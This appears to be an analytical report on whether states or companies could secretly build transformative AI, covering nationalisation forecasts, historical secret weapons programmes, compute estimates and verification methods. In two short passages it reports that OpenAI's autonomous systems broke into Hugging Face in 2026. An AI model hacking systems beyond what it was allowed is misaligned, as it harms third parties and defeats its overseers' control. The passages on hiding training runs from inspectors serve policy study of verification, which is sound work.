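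Governments have data that no company can buy, such as surveillance and battlefield records, but they lack the millions of customers whose requests show developers where a model fails.

Taking over a company would solve most of these problems at once, but in the United States it would need some legal preparation. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. They could not classify a company's independent research without a contract, a purchase or a new law, and each of these would bring more people into the secret.

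A state could also steal a model. In one scenario that national security professionals described to Harris and Harris, an American laboratory gets close to superintelligence, the Chinese government notices and takes what it needs to reproduce the work, Chinese agents quietly sabotage the laboratory, and Chinese companies finish the job. Those companies would still need many chips to improve on the stolen model. The US government could not do this at home, because its agencies do not spy on American companies.

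### Why some people expect a government project

The forum arguments of 2012 and 2013 were mostly about resources. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, had a budget of billions, thousands of mathematicians and a duty to stay ahead in computing. The Singularity Institute had none of these. *Snowdenizing UFAI* names the American defence and intelligence agencies as top candidates to build AGI because they could get massive funding and at least some of the best researchers. That guess was reasonable when no company was spending billions on AGI, but it is much weaker now. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cumulative investment in US data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. The US intelligence budget, civilian and military, was about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024.

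In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom was less sure that a project would need to be large. He thought AI might take a very large research programme, or that a small group or even a lone programmer might build it using decades of other people's work. But he expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that looked close to success. A powerful state might also target foreign projects through espionage, bribery, threats or force. Governments could do this only if they saw the breakthrough coming, and Bostrom saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking hard for promising AI projects. He thought such projects could be difficult to find because a researcher might need only a personal computer, although the most capable researchers have usually published papers and given talks that could help identify them.

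Training has become so expensive since Bostrom wrote that officials can identify the leading projects from news reports. This makes it easier for a government to take over a project than he expected. The expense also makes a small secret laboratory less likely to develop transformative AI first, unless someone finds a much cheaper method.

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected frightening demonstrations to persuade officials, such as an AI that hacked critical systems or helped a novice make a biological weapon. The discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories might also persuade them. He predicted that the leading laboratories would then merge, more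 or less voluntarily, that Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government would not have to own them.

His main reason is security. He doubts that any private company could protect its model weights from all-out Chinese espionage, and he thinks this alone makes a government project necessary. He also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of such a powerful weapon, and that competing companies would rush through an intelligence explosion unless someone made them slow down together. These arguments are about what officials should do, so they support a forecast only if officials come to accept them.

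Something close to one of Aschenbrenner's triggers happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The government responded with a voluntary accord and a task force, and Khaleej Times reports that President Trump has resisted tighter regulation. An alarming incident therefore does not necessarily lead straight to a government takeover. However, Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, and he expected the government to be late and clumsy.

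Aschenbrenner's project would not be covert. Even if the research were classified, everyone would know the project existed if Congress had voted trillions of dollars for it. He notes that Congress and the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. He advises against repeating that secrecy and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. His argument therefore supports state control much more than it supports hidden state control.

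The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to study the two countries' relations. In November 2024, its top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The specific measures were more modest than that comparison suggests. The Commission wanted the government to have authority to sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The proposal shows that the motive for a government programme has respectable support in Washington, but it appeared in a public report, so it isn't evidence of whether such a programme would be secret.

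Harris and Harris come closer to describing a covert programme. Their 12-month investigation included interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory researchers and data centre builders. They want the project to have a new data centre, perhaps on the scale of a gigawatt, with security built in from the start, and to work with an intelligence operation that disrupts similar projects abroad. They removed several passages from the public version, including some on what the AI would do.

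Much of Harris and Harris's evidence comes from anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot check the claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If the claim is true, it justifies better security at the companies at least as much as it justifies a state project, and Harris and Harris say that many of the measures they propose could begin without one. Their interviews also count against the idea that the US government already has a secret programme at the frontier. One former researcher told them that officials do not really know what happens in the laboratories, and they think the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the American government does. A former researcher would not necessarily know about a covert programme, but it would be strange for its managers to be so badly informed about their main competitors.

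### Objections and replies

AI researchers are still active in public life. In the early 1940s, many of the best physicists stopped publishing on fission and moved to places they could not name. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). That is several times the size of the core team that Aschenbrenner imagined.

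People who suspect a hidden programme reply that researchers could stay in their jobs while a few executives steered the work for the government. They compare this to the atomic bomb project, where most workers did not know what they were making. This is plausible for people who build data centres or write ordinary software, but less so for those who train and test the model, because they can see what it does.

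Another objection is that governments can buy what they need. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts most of Aschenbrenner's premises, including the huge investment and the military importance of AGI, but rejects his conclusion. Every modern army depends on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet no government hid the industries that produce them. A rival that understands electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the engineers and the blueprints, so a government only needs to keep the last few steps of production secret. If a model is likewise an input that becomes useful only with the right tools and background information, a government can leave the model in private hands and classify what it adds.

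A reader of the post replied that giant training clusters are AI's equivalent of uranium enrichment, a difficult industrial step that a state can watch and control, and that electricity and the internet have no such step. The reader also defended Aschenbrenner's view that better algorithms would become national secrets, because each improvement reduces the size of the cluster a rival needs. The people who know those algorithms would then have to join the secret project too.

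Both sides have a point, and they disagree about how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a military result. Hacking may take very little, since OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face without anyone turning them into a weapon first. Analysing intelligence seems to take more, because the Pentagon wants to train models further on its own classified data. Even if there is a bottleneck, a government does not have to build anything. It can restrict chip exports or impose security rules on companies, which is cheaper than taking them over.

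Other critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. An opinion article in Mint calls AI development and the bomb project "polar opposites" because the US government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science. The article is right that the government is not in charge of AI today, but it overstates how far the government led in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard saw the possibility of a bomb before officials did and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. Situational Awareness recounts that Enrico Fermi then waited months to receive only $6,000 for his research, and that the full effort began in December 1941. Private researchers can therefore be ahead of the state for years before it takes over. AI companies have a larger lead than the physicists did because they can raise their own money, whereas Fermi needed the government's.

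In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts that comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project conveys the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. But she points out that the harm from AI comes later and more indirectly, when people misuse a model that a company has released to them. A state that kept its model secret would give up the revenue, feedback and unplanned uses that public release brings AI companies. The Manhattan Project gave up nothing comparable by staying secret, because nuclear weapons would not have been released to the public anyway.

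### Three secret programmes that people later found out about

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war. Roughly nine-tenths of the money went on factories and producing uranium and plutonium, and only a small part on designing the bomb at Los Alamos. In frontier AI, too, most of the money goes on hardware, and a fairly small group does the central research.

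The government hid the Manhattan Project from American voters better than from the Soviet Union. It divided the work so finely that few people understood the whole. A handful of congressional leaders learned of the project in 1944 so that they could approve the money, and Harry Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, after he had become president. The Soviet Union knew much earlier because the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed on information from inside Los Alamos. In August 1949 it tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Commenters on *Snowdenizing UFAI* disagree about how much this spying mattered, and one argues that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without it.

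Wartime also made the Manhattan Project's cost easier to hide. US defence spending was then well over a third of GDP, so the project made up only about 1% of the defence budget even in its most expensive year, when it cost 0.4% of GDP. Defence spending is now about 3% of GDP, so an AI project that cost 0.4% of GDP would make up more than a tenth of the defence budget.

Britain's code-breaking agency, GCHQ, kept a much smaller secret for much longer. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked there, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. Academics in the United States discovered the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1977. GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997.

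This secret lasted 27 years because it was a few ideas known to a few mathematicians. But GCHQ was alone in having the basic idea for only about six years, and a working method for about three. A state can hide a discovery for decades and still lose its lead within a few years, because outsiders often work on the same problem.

The most recent case is China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light to print the smallest features on computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype nearly filled a factory floor and could generate the light, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for doing so was 2028. Huawei coordinated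 a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and some recruits worked under false names.

| Programme | People | Equipment | Secrecy | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak | Reactors and enormous factories | About three years | Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later |
| GCHQ cryptography | A handful | Pen and paper | 27 years | Academics published the same ideas within seven years |
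| Chinese lithography | Thousands | A large prototype and many suppliers | Less than a year after completion of the prototype | ASML already sold working machines |

A secret effort to train the world's best model would most resemble the Manhattan Project in scale, since it would need industrial plant and a lot of electricity. Its organisation would be closer to that of China's lithography programme, in which the state relies on a company, hires specialists from foreign competitors and gives them cover stories. The lithography programme had an easier task than a covert AI programme trying to be first, because its engineers knew from ASML's machines that the technology could work. Its general aim was also no secret, as China had openly sought independence in chipmaking for years.

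The cryptography case resembles only one part of AI research, the discovery of a better algorithm. A state could keep such a discovery secret within a small office. But to benefit from it, the state would still have to train a model, and the size of the data centre would depend on how much computation the algorithm saved. All three cases are secrets that came out, so they exclude any that are still kept.

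### How large a national project could be

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how much computation the United States could put into a single training run by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho, who work at or with the research organisation Epoch AI, assume that the US government starts the project, pools the private sector's chips and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and spending on Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

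Their calculation uses the higher figure for three years. They assume that 80% of the money goes on hardware, that chips give 30% more performance per dollar each year, and that the final run lasts 100 days. One dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second on Nvidia's H100 chip at 16-bit precision. Chips in training achieve about 40% of their maximum speed, but less precise 8-bit arithmetic doubles that maximum:

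0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave them the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two results. It is 500 times their estimate of the training compute for Grok 3, the largest training run known when they wrote, and about 10,000 times their figure for GPT-4.

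The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho do not think electricity would be the main limit. Companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

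These results depend on some generous assumptions. Berg and Ho take the money and political support as given. They warn that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could cut off the supply just when the government most wanted it. Huge orders might also raise chip prices. Developers normally do a series of smaller test runs before a large one, and more money does not speed these up much. Berg and Ho do not predict that a national project will happen, and they leave open how secret it would be.

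A secret project on this scale is hard to believe, given their estimates. The higher annual cost is more than twice the whole US intelligence budget. The project would also need most of the country's AI chips, so the companies that use those chips now would have to give them up or work for the project. Pooling existing resources is the main attraction of a takeover for a state, but it is also the hardest part to hide. Berg and Ho calculate that pooling alone would make the largest project four to five times bigger and bring progress forward by about a year.

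A smaller programme is more realistic. On the same assumptions about price, speed and running time, a run the size of Grok 3's would take about 60,000 H100 chips and 80 megawatts, and cost roughly $3 billion, including buildings and power. A large state could afford that and might disguise it as an ordinary supercomputing centre. But the run would only have matched the best-known run of early 2025. To overtake the companies, the state would need a much better algorithm, stolen weights or a far larger data centre. Whether outsiders would detect the site depends heavily on which of these the state chose.

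### What governments are known to be doing

The closest thing to an official American AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it to speed up research by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data. The order compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in compute, according to Townhall, which is about 1% of what Berg and Ho's project would spend in a year.

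The Genesis Mission's existence and stated purpose are public, but a covert programme can hide its true purpose behind a public one. The Department of Energy, which runs the mission, would provide better cover than most agencies because it also oversees the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. No public evidence suggests that the department is hiding such a programme, and the developers who supply the compute would be well placed to notice if one huge training run replaced the scientific work.

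Most of the Pentagon's known activity is using commercial models for secret work. It was already using the companies' systems to analyse targets in Iran when The Decoder published *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. In May 2026 the department announced deals to use AI from Nvidia, Google and SpaceX on its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). By September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), which also describes the first use of frontier models tuned for the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how closely the military works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept had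 to sue to get.

With classified use of this kind, the public may not know which targets a model helped to select, but it knows who made the model, and outside researchers can test the commercial version. A covert programme would hide the capability itself, so a growing number of military contracts is weak evidence that a government is secretly building transformative AI. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because the Pentagon would have less reason to negotiate with several companies and hurry from one supplier to another if it had a better model of its own. This inference is not conclusive, since the officials who sign these contracts might not have clearance to know about such a model.

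Training on classified data is an intermediate case. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to put a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre and train it on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until then, models could be used on classified data but not trained on it. The government would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would rarely have access. Officials planned to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

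Outsiders could not test the resulting model, so its abilities would be partly secret. They would have a fair idea of where it started, since it would begin as a copy of a model the company already had. The plan would become more like a covert programme if the government kept adding compute and research until its version was well ahead of anything the company could build. Nothing in the published plan suggests training on that scale.

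Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force for coordinating policy. It will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton leads it while also serving as director of national intelligence, and Trump has told it to keep the country ahead in AI. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role of the federal government. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists religious organisations and consumers among the groups it will consult, which would be unusual for a secret weapons programme.

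Its early work has looked more like regulation. Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). One of his priorities is a system for companies to report incidents. A related task force at the Justice Department coordinates investigations and prosecutions, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

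The task force could still recommend deeper state involvement, which some people outside government want. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that does not belong in the hands of oligarchs. He wants public ownership, which would begin with an open political fight. Public ownership would also remove the main obstacle to a later covert programme, because the government would already have the companies' researchers and chips, and could classify their work without first having to buy the companies or persuade them to cooperate.

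## Whether a secret programme would be detected

A government that took over its AI companies would still have to hide the work from other governments. If the programme were as large as the leading commercial data centres, rivals would see the buildings but not know what was happening inside. A programme the size of Grok 3's training run, which used about 60,000 chips and 80 megawatts of power, might go unnoticed for years. Secret weapons programmes have lasted between about two and sixteen years before outsiders discovered them, in most cases through an insider or someone close to the programme.

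### What a large AI effort reveals

| Signal | Who can see it | Why it misses programmes | Why it raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chipmakers, resellers, customs officers, readers of public tenders | Smuggled chips leave false records or none | Universities and companies buy the same chips |
| Electricity and cooling | Power companies, satellites that measure heat | 80 megawatts is a normal load for a data centre | All data centres use power and give off heat |
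| Construction | Anyone who buys satellite images | A building's shell doesn't show its purpose | Many similar sites are going up |
| Recruitment | Colleagues, rival employers, intelligence agencies | A small team leaves few gaps elsewhere | Researchers go quiet for many reasons |
| Insiders | Journalists, inspectors, foreign agencies | Loyalty or fear keeps people silent | Informants may exaggerate or lie |
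| Intercepted communications | Intelligence agencies | Encryption hides the content | Analysts misread fragments |

Nobody can measure how often these signals miss a covert AI programme, because no such programme has come to light. False alarms are easier to reason about. Suppose there are 1,000 large data centres, one of them houses a covert programme, and a test flags 80% of covert sites and 5% of innocent ones. The test will flag about 50 innocent sites, so a flagged site has less than a 2% chance of being the covert one. If analysts only count sites that are also flagged by a second, independent test with the same error rates, the chance rises to about 20%, but they will miss the covert site 36% of the time.

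Purchasing records have already revealed a good deal about China's armed forces. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred military tenders issued over six months, according to Taipei Times (2025). Reuters separately reviewed tenders and found demand for Huawei's chips, but could not verify all of them. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* cites evidence that the military also wants advanced American-designed chips. *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers with restricted AI chips* (Baptista, 2026) reports on one set of university purchases, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract at Minzu University of China for a facial recognition server. Such records show who wants chips and for what stated purpose, but they are much weaker evidence of what the buyer eventually trains, and a covert programme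 would have good reason not to publish a tender.

A programme's electricity use can reveal its size. Berg and Ho calculate that expanding the site planned at Homer City, Pennsylvania, to the 7.4 gigawatts of a full national project would take about 6% of the state's generating capacity, which the grid operator could hardly overlook. The 80-megawatt programme would draw about a hundredth as much power as the full project.

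Foreign agencies would use spies as well as outside observation to find a secret programme. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a state that recruits agents at all levels of a rival's project while its specialists study the site's power use and electromagnetic emissions. The article is about theft, but an agency must find a project before it can steal from it. Many critical data-centre components come mostly or only from China, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, so an American project's large orders could alert Chinese suppliers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but also flood agencies with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more.

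### How many chips the public can account for

Public trackers cover a minority of the world's AI computing power. A dataset that Epoch AI researchers published in 2025 covered an estimated 10–20% of the total performance of all AI supercomputers that March. The largest sites are the easiest to track because they draw roughly a gigawatt and need permits, power lines and rows of cooling equipment. Most of what the trackers miss is probably commercial, because cloud companies rarely publish how many chips each building holds. Chipmakers and intelligence agencies can see more than the public, but how much more is secret.

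Smuggling makes even the chipmakers' records unreliable. American rules require exporters to trace chips to their final users, but C4ADS finds that gaps in enforcement remain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median is more than twice the number in the 60,000-chip programme, but the smuggled chips went to many buyers, and a government would have to gather them in one place, or at least connect them, to use them for a frontier project. The wide range also shows how little outsiders know, and at its low end there would be too few smuggled chips to supply such a programme.

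### What inspectors could check under an agreement

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Three reports examine how it could work for AI if governments agreed to cooperate. No such agreement exists, so for now detecting a secret programme depends on intelligence agencies, journalists and insiders.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could check on each other. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and a hidden site may be hard to spot. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras. Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. This would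 work only if no state could extract a chip's secret key and fake the replies.

Most of Scher and Thiergart's other methods need years of research. They expect that adding secure monitoring processors to existing servers will take one to three years, and that putting better-protected chips into wide use will take two to five. Two trends could make these methods inadequate before they are ready. If a state can train one model across many sites, inspectors may have to monitor sites with only 5,000 chips. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate they use. A model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. An agreement that exempted sites below a fixed size would therefore miss more training each year.

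Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for months. They propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors outside the chips that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start these three with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Some chip security features are already common, but many of the devices needed for the technical layers do not exist yet, and a determined state could probably get around those layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images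 only as a supplement.

The six layers have been described as largely independent. A power sensor and a whistleblower plausibly are independent of each other, but the three layers that depend on people are less likely to be. If staff are too loyal or too frightened to report a programme, they will probably also lie in interviews and turn away foreign recruiters. This matters most for hidden sites, since a sensor can only monitor chips it is connected to.

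The most recent of the three reports deals with hidden projects directly. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 methods for enforcing a ban on some kinds of AI research. Eight are for covert projects, in this order of priority:

- Whistleblower channels, with rewards and asylum. The American financial regulator's programme pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.
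- Intelligence gathering on organisations already under suspicion, including their hiring and chip rentals.
- Intelligence gathering to find organisations that nobody suspects yet.
- Interviews with researchers and officials, which chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to conduct.
- International search warrants. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.
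- Public statements by national leaders that covert work is a serious offence, even under orders.
- Lie detection, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening.
- Sting operations against people willing to work for a covert project or sell it chips.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to detect a secret programme, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. About half the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert team would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas work at scale. If it borrowed time on a monitored cluster, inspectors who reviewed the training code might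 notice an unfamiliar method.

There are also few people to watch. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier research. This advantage would disappear if AI systems took over the research, because a covert programme would then need chips but hardly any staff who might reveal it. Of the changes Scher considers, this one would most weaken the detection methods that are ready today.

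### A simple model of detection

Suppose that outsiders have the same chance p of discovering a programme in every year that it runs. The chance that it stays hidden for t years is then:

P(hidden for t years) = (1 − p)^t

If a secret programme has a 10% chance of being detected each year, it has a 73% chance of staying hidden for three years. If the annual chance of detection is 30%, that falls to 34%. A state that needed only one year would have a 90% chance of staying hidden in the first case and 70% in the second. Finishing in one year instead of three therefore protects a programme about as well as security that cuts the annual chance of detection from 30% to 10%.

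The yearly chance of detection depends on several channels, such as chip records, power use, satellite images, recruitment and informants. If each of five independent channels has a 20% chance of revealing the programme in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

One good cover story can defeat several detection channels at once. If a state passes the site off as a weather-forecasting centre, that explains the chips, the electricity and the building. Suppose half of all programmes have such a cover and face a 5% chance of discovery through each channel, while the others face 35%. The average chance per channel is still 20%, but the overall chance of discovery falls from 67%, the figure for independent channels, to about 55%. If all five channels always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance would be only 20%, the same as for one channel.

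Differences between programmes also distort the forecast over time. If every programme had a 20% chance of being detected each year, about 11% would still be hidden after ten years. If half had a 5% chance and half had a 35% chance, about 31% would still be hidden, because careless programmes tend to be caught early and most of those left are good at hiding. A long period without any discovery is therefore less reassuring than the simple formula suggests.

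### How long weapons programmes stayed hidden

| Programme | Began | Discovered | Time hidden | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | About 10 years | A defector, and inspections after a war |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | About 6 years | Photographs taken inside |
| Iranian enrichment site at Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | About 2 years | An exiled opposition group |
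| Iranian enrichment site at Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | About 3 years | Western intelligence agencies |

Together these programmes ran for about 37 years and were discovered five times, which gives a yearly chance of discovery of about 14%. At that rate, a programme would have a 65% chance of staying hidden for three years.

The result depends on what counts as a programme and as a discovery. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then expanded its work on them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. If the leak counts as the discovery, the yearly chance of discovery rises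 to about 19%. Iran began working on enrichment in 1985, long before it built Natanz. Counting the earlier work and Natanz as one programme, discovered in 2002, lowers the figure to about 8%.

All these figures are probably too high for an average secret programme, since the table leaves out any that nobody has found. But they may be too low for a state under close watch. Iraq's yearly chance of discovery certainly changed over time. International inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material in the 1980s and missed the secret work, then uncovered it within months once Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave them much wider access.

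Satellites could photograph the Syrian building for years without showing that it contained a reactor, and Israel became certain only after it obtained pictures from the inside. The public tends to learn of secret programmes later than governments do. American, British and French agencies had been following Fordow for some time before their leaders announced it in September 2009, a few days after Iran admitted to the site in a letter to inspectors.

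An AI programme would be harder to detect than these nuclear programmes in some ways and easier in others. Inspectors can find uranium particles from an enrichment plant by swabbing surfaces, but a training run leaves no comparable trace. However, a frontier data centre uses far more electricity than Natanz or Fordow, and its hardware comes from a handful of factories. The pace of AI development favours the secret programme, because Syria's reactor stayed hidden for roughly six years, and ChatGPT had existed for less time than that by late 2026.

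### How much computing power a state could hide

The most detailed published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its July 2026 scenario, "Plan A", imagines a verified deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in large data centres and inspectors could use sales records to find the rest. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of useful computing power is in large data centres.

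Even a small share of the world's AI computing power could support a large secret programme. The plan's analysis of covert projects assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. A passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Plan A* gives an 80% chance that China could then hold back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, 25 times the 60,000-chip programme, but it does not yet account for the chance of finding the project later.

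These are estimates of how much a state could hide, not of the yearly chance of finding it, so they aren't directly comparable with the 14% from the weapons cases. The two can still be combined, because the plan relies on the covert project being slow, and a slow project gives even a modest yearly chance of discovery time to add up. The group's best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio holds for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the power would take 36 times as long. An explosion that took the open projects four months would then take the hidden one 12 years, or between about 4 and 21 years across the range. At a 14% yearly chance of discovery, a programme has about a 56% chance of staying secret for four years and an 18% chance for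 12.

The slowdown is the weak point. The group admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. If someone discovered a much more efficient algorithm, the hidden chips might be enough for a covert project. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040*, as the scenario is also called, asked how the deal could survive once both governments had such an algorithm and either could run it in secret. Astral Codex Ten accepts that agreements that don't depend on trust become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model.

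Kokotajlo's partial reply is that anyone who thinks a covert team could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny fraction of the world's chips should also expect the open projects to get there in a few months. In that case, the hidden programme is not the most urgent problem. This is a good argument for making a deal early, but it does not make the deal easier to verify.

### Whether rivals would stop what they found

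The risk of detection affects a state's decision only if detection would have consequences. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack and in the last resort by bombing the data centres. They argued that this threat would deter every state from making such a bid, and called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the leading powers are already in this standoff, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

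States do sometimes attack or sabotage a rival's programme. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007, within months of obtaining photographs of it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium, so sabotage may only delay a programme.

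The main objection is that the argument assumes rivals would detect the project in time. A rival has to find the project, understand its purpose, decide to risk an attack and succeed before the other side's lead becomes decisive. Suppose a covert project needs two years and faces a 30% chance of discovery each year, which gives its rivals a 51% chance of finding it. If there is then a 70% chance that they decide to attack and a 70% chance that the attack works, they stop the project only about 25% of the time. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage might accept those odds.

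The argument is stronger for large commercial data centres, whose locations are publicly known, but rivals would still struggle to learn in time what was happening inside. From the outside, a data centre in which AI systems are rapidly improving one another may look much like one that is answering customers' questions, so rivals would need a source inside. If they had a 30% chance per year of learning the truth and the decisive phase lasted three months, their chance of finding out in time would be less than 9%. They could attack earlier, on suspicion, but would risk a war over a project that might be harmless.

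Governments have made that kind of mistake before. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because their intelligence agencies had concluded that it still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors searched the country afterwards and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The same agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, which made them readier to believe that Iraq was rebuilding it.

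## Advanced AI kept secret inside a company

A company with an unreleased model has much less to hide than a government with a secret programme. It is already publicly known that the company owns data centres, employs AI researchers and trains models. The company only has to hide how good its newest model is, and in most places it can legally do so by not releasing the model.

On this route, a developer finishes a model that is clearly better than anything on sale, and its researchers use it to write code, run experiments and prepare the next model. The company delays the release, perhaps to keep its advantage or because the model could help criminals or did badly in safety tests. Customers, journalists and officials judge progress in AI by the models they can use. If a company finished a new model every six months and released each one six months later, the public would always be one model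 behind. Just before each release, the best public model would be almost a year old.

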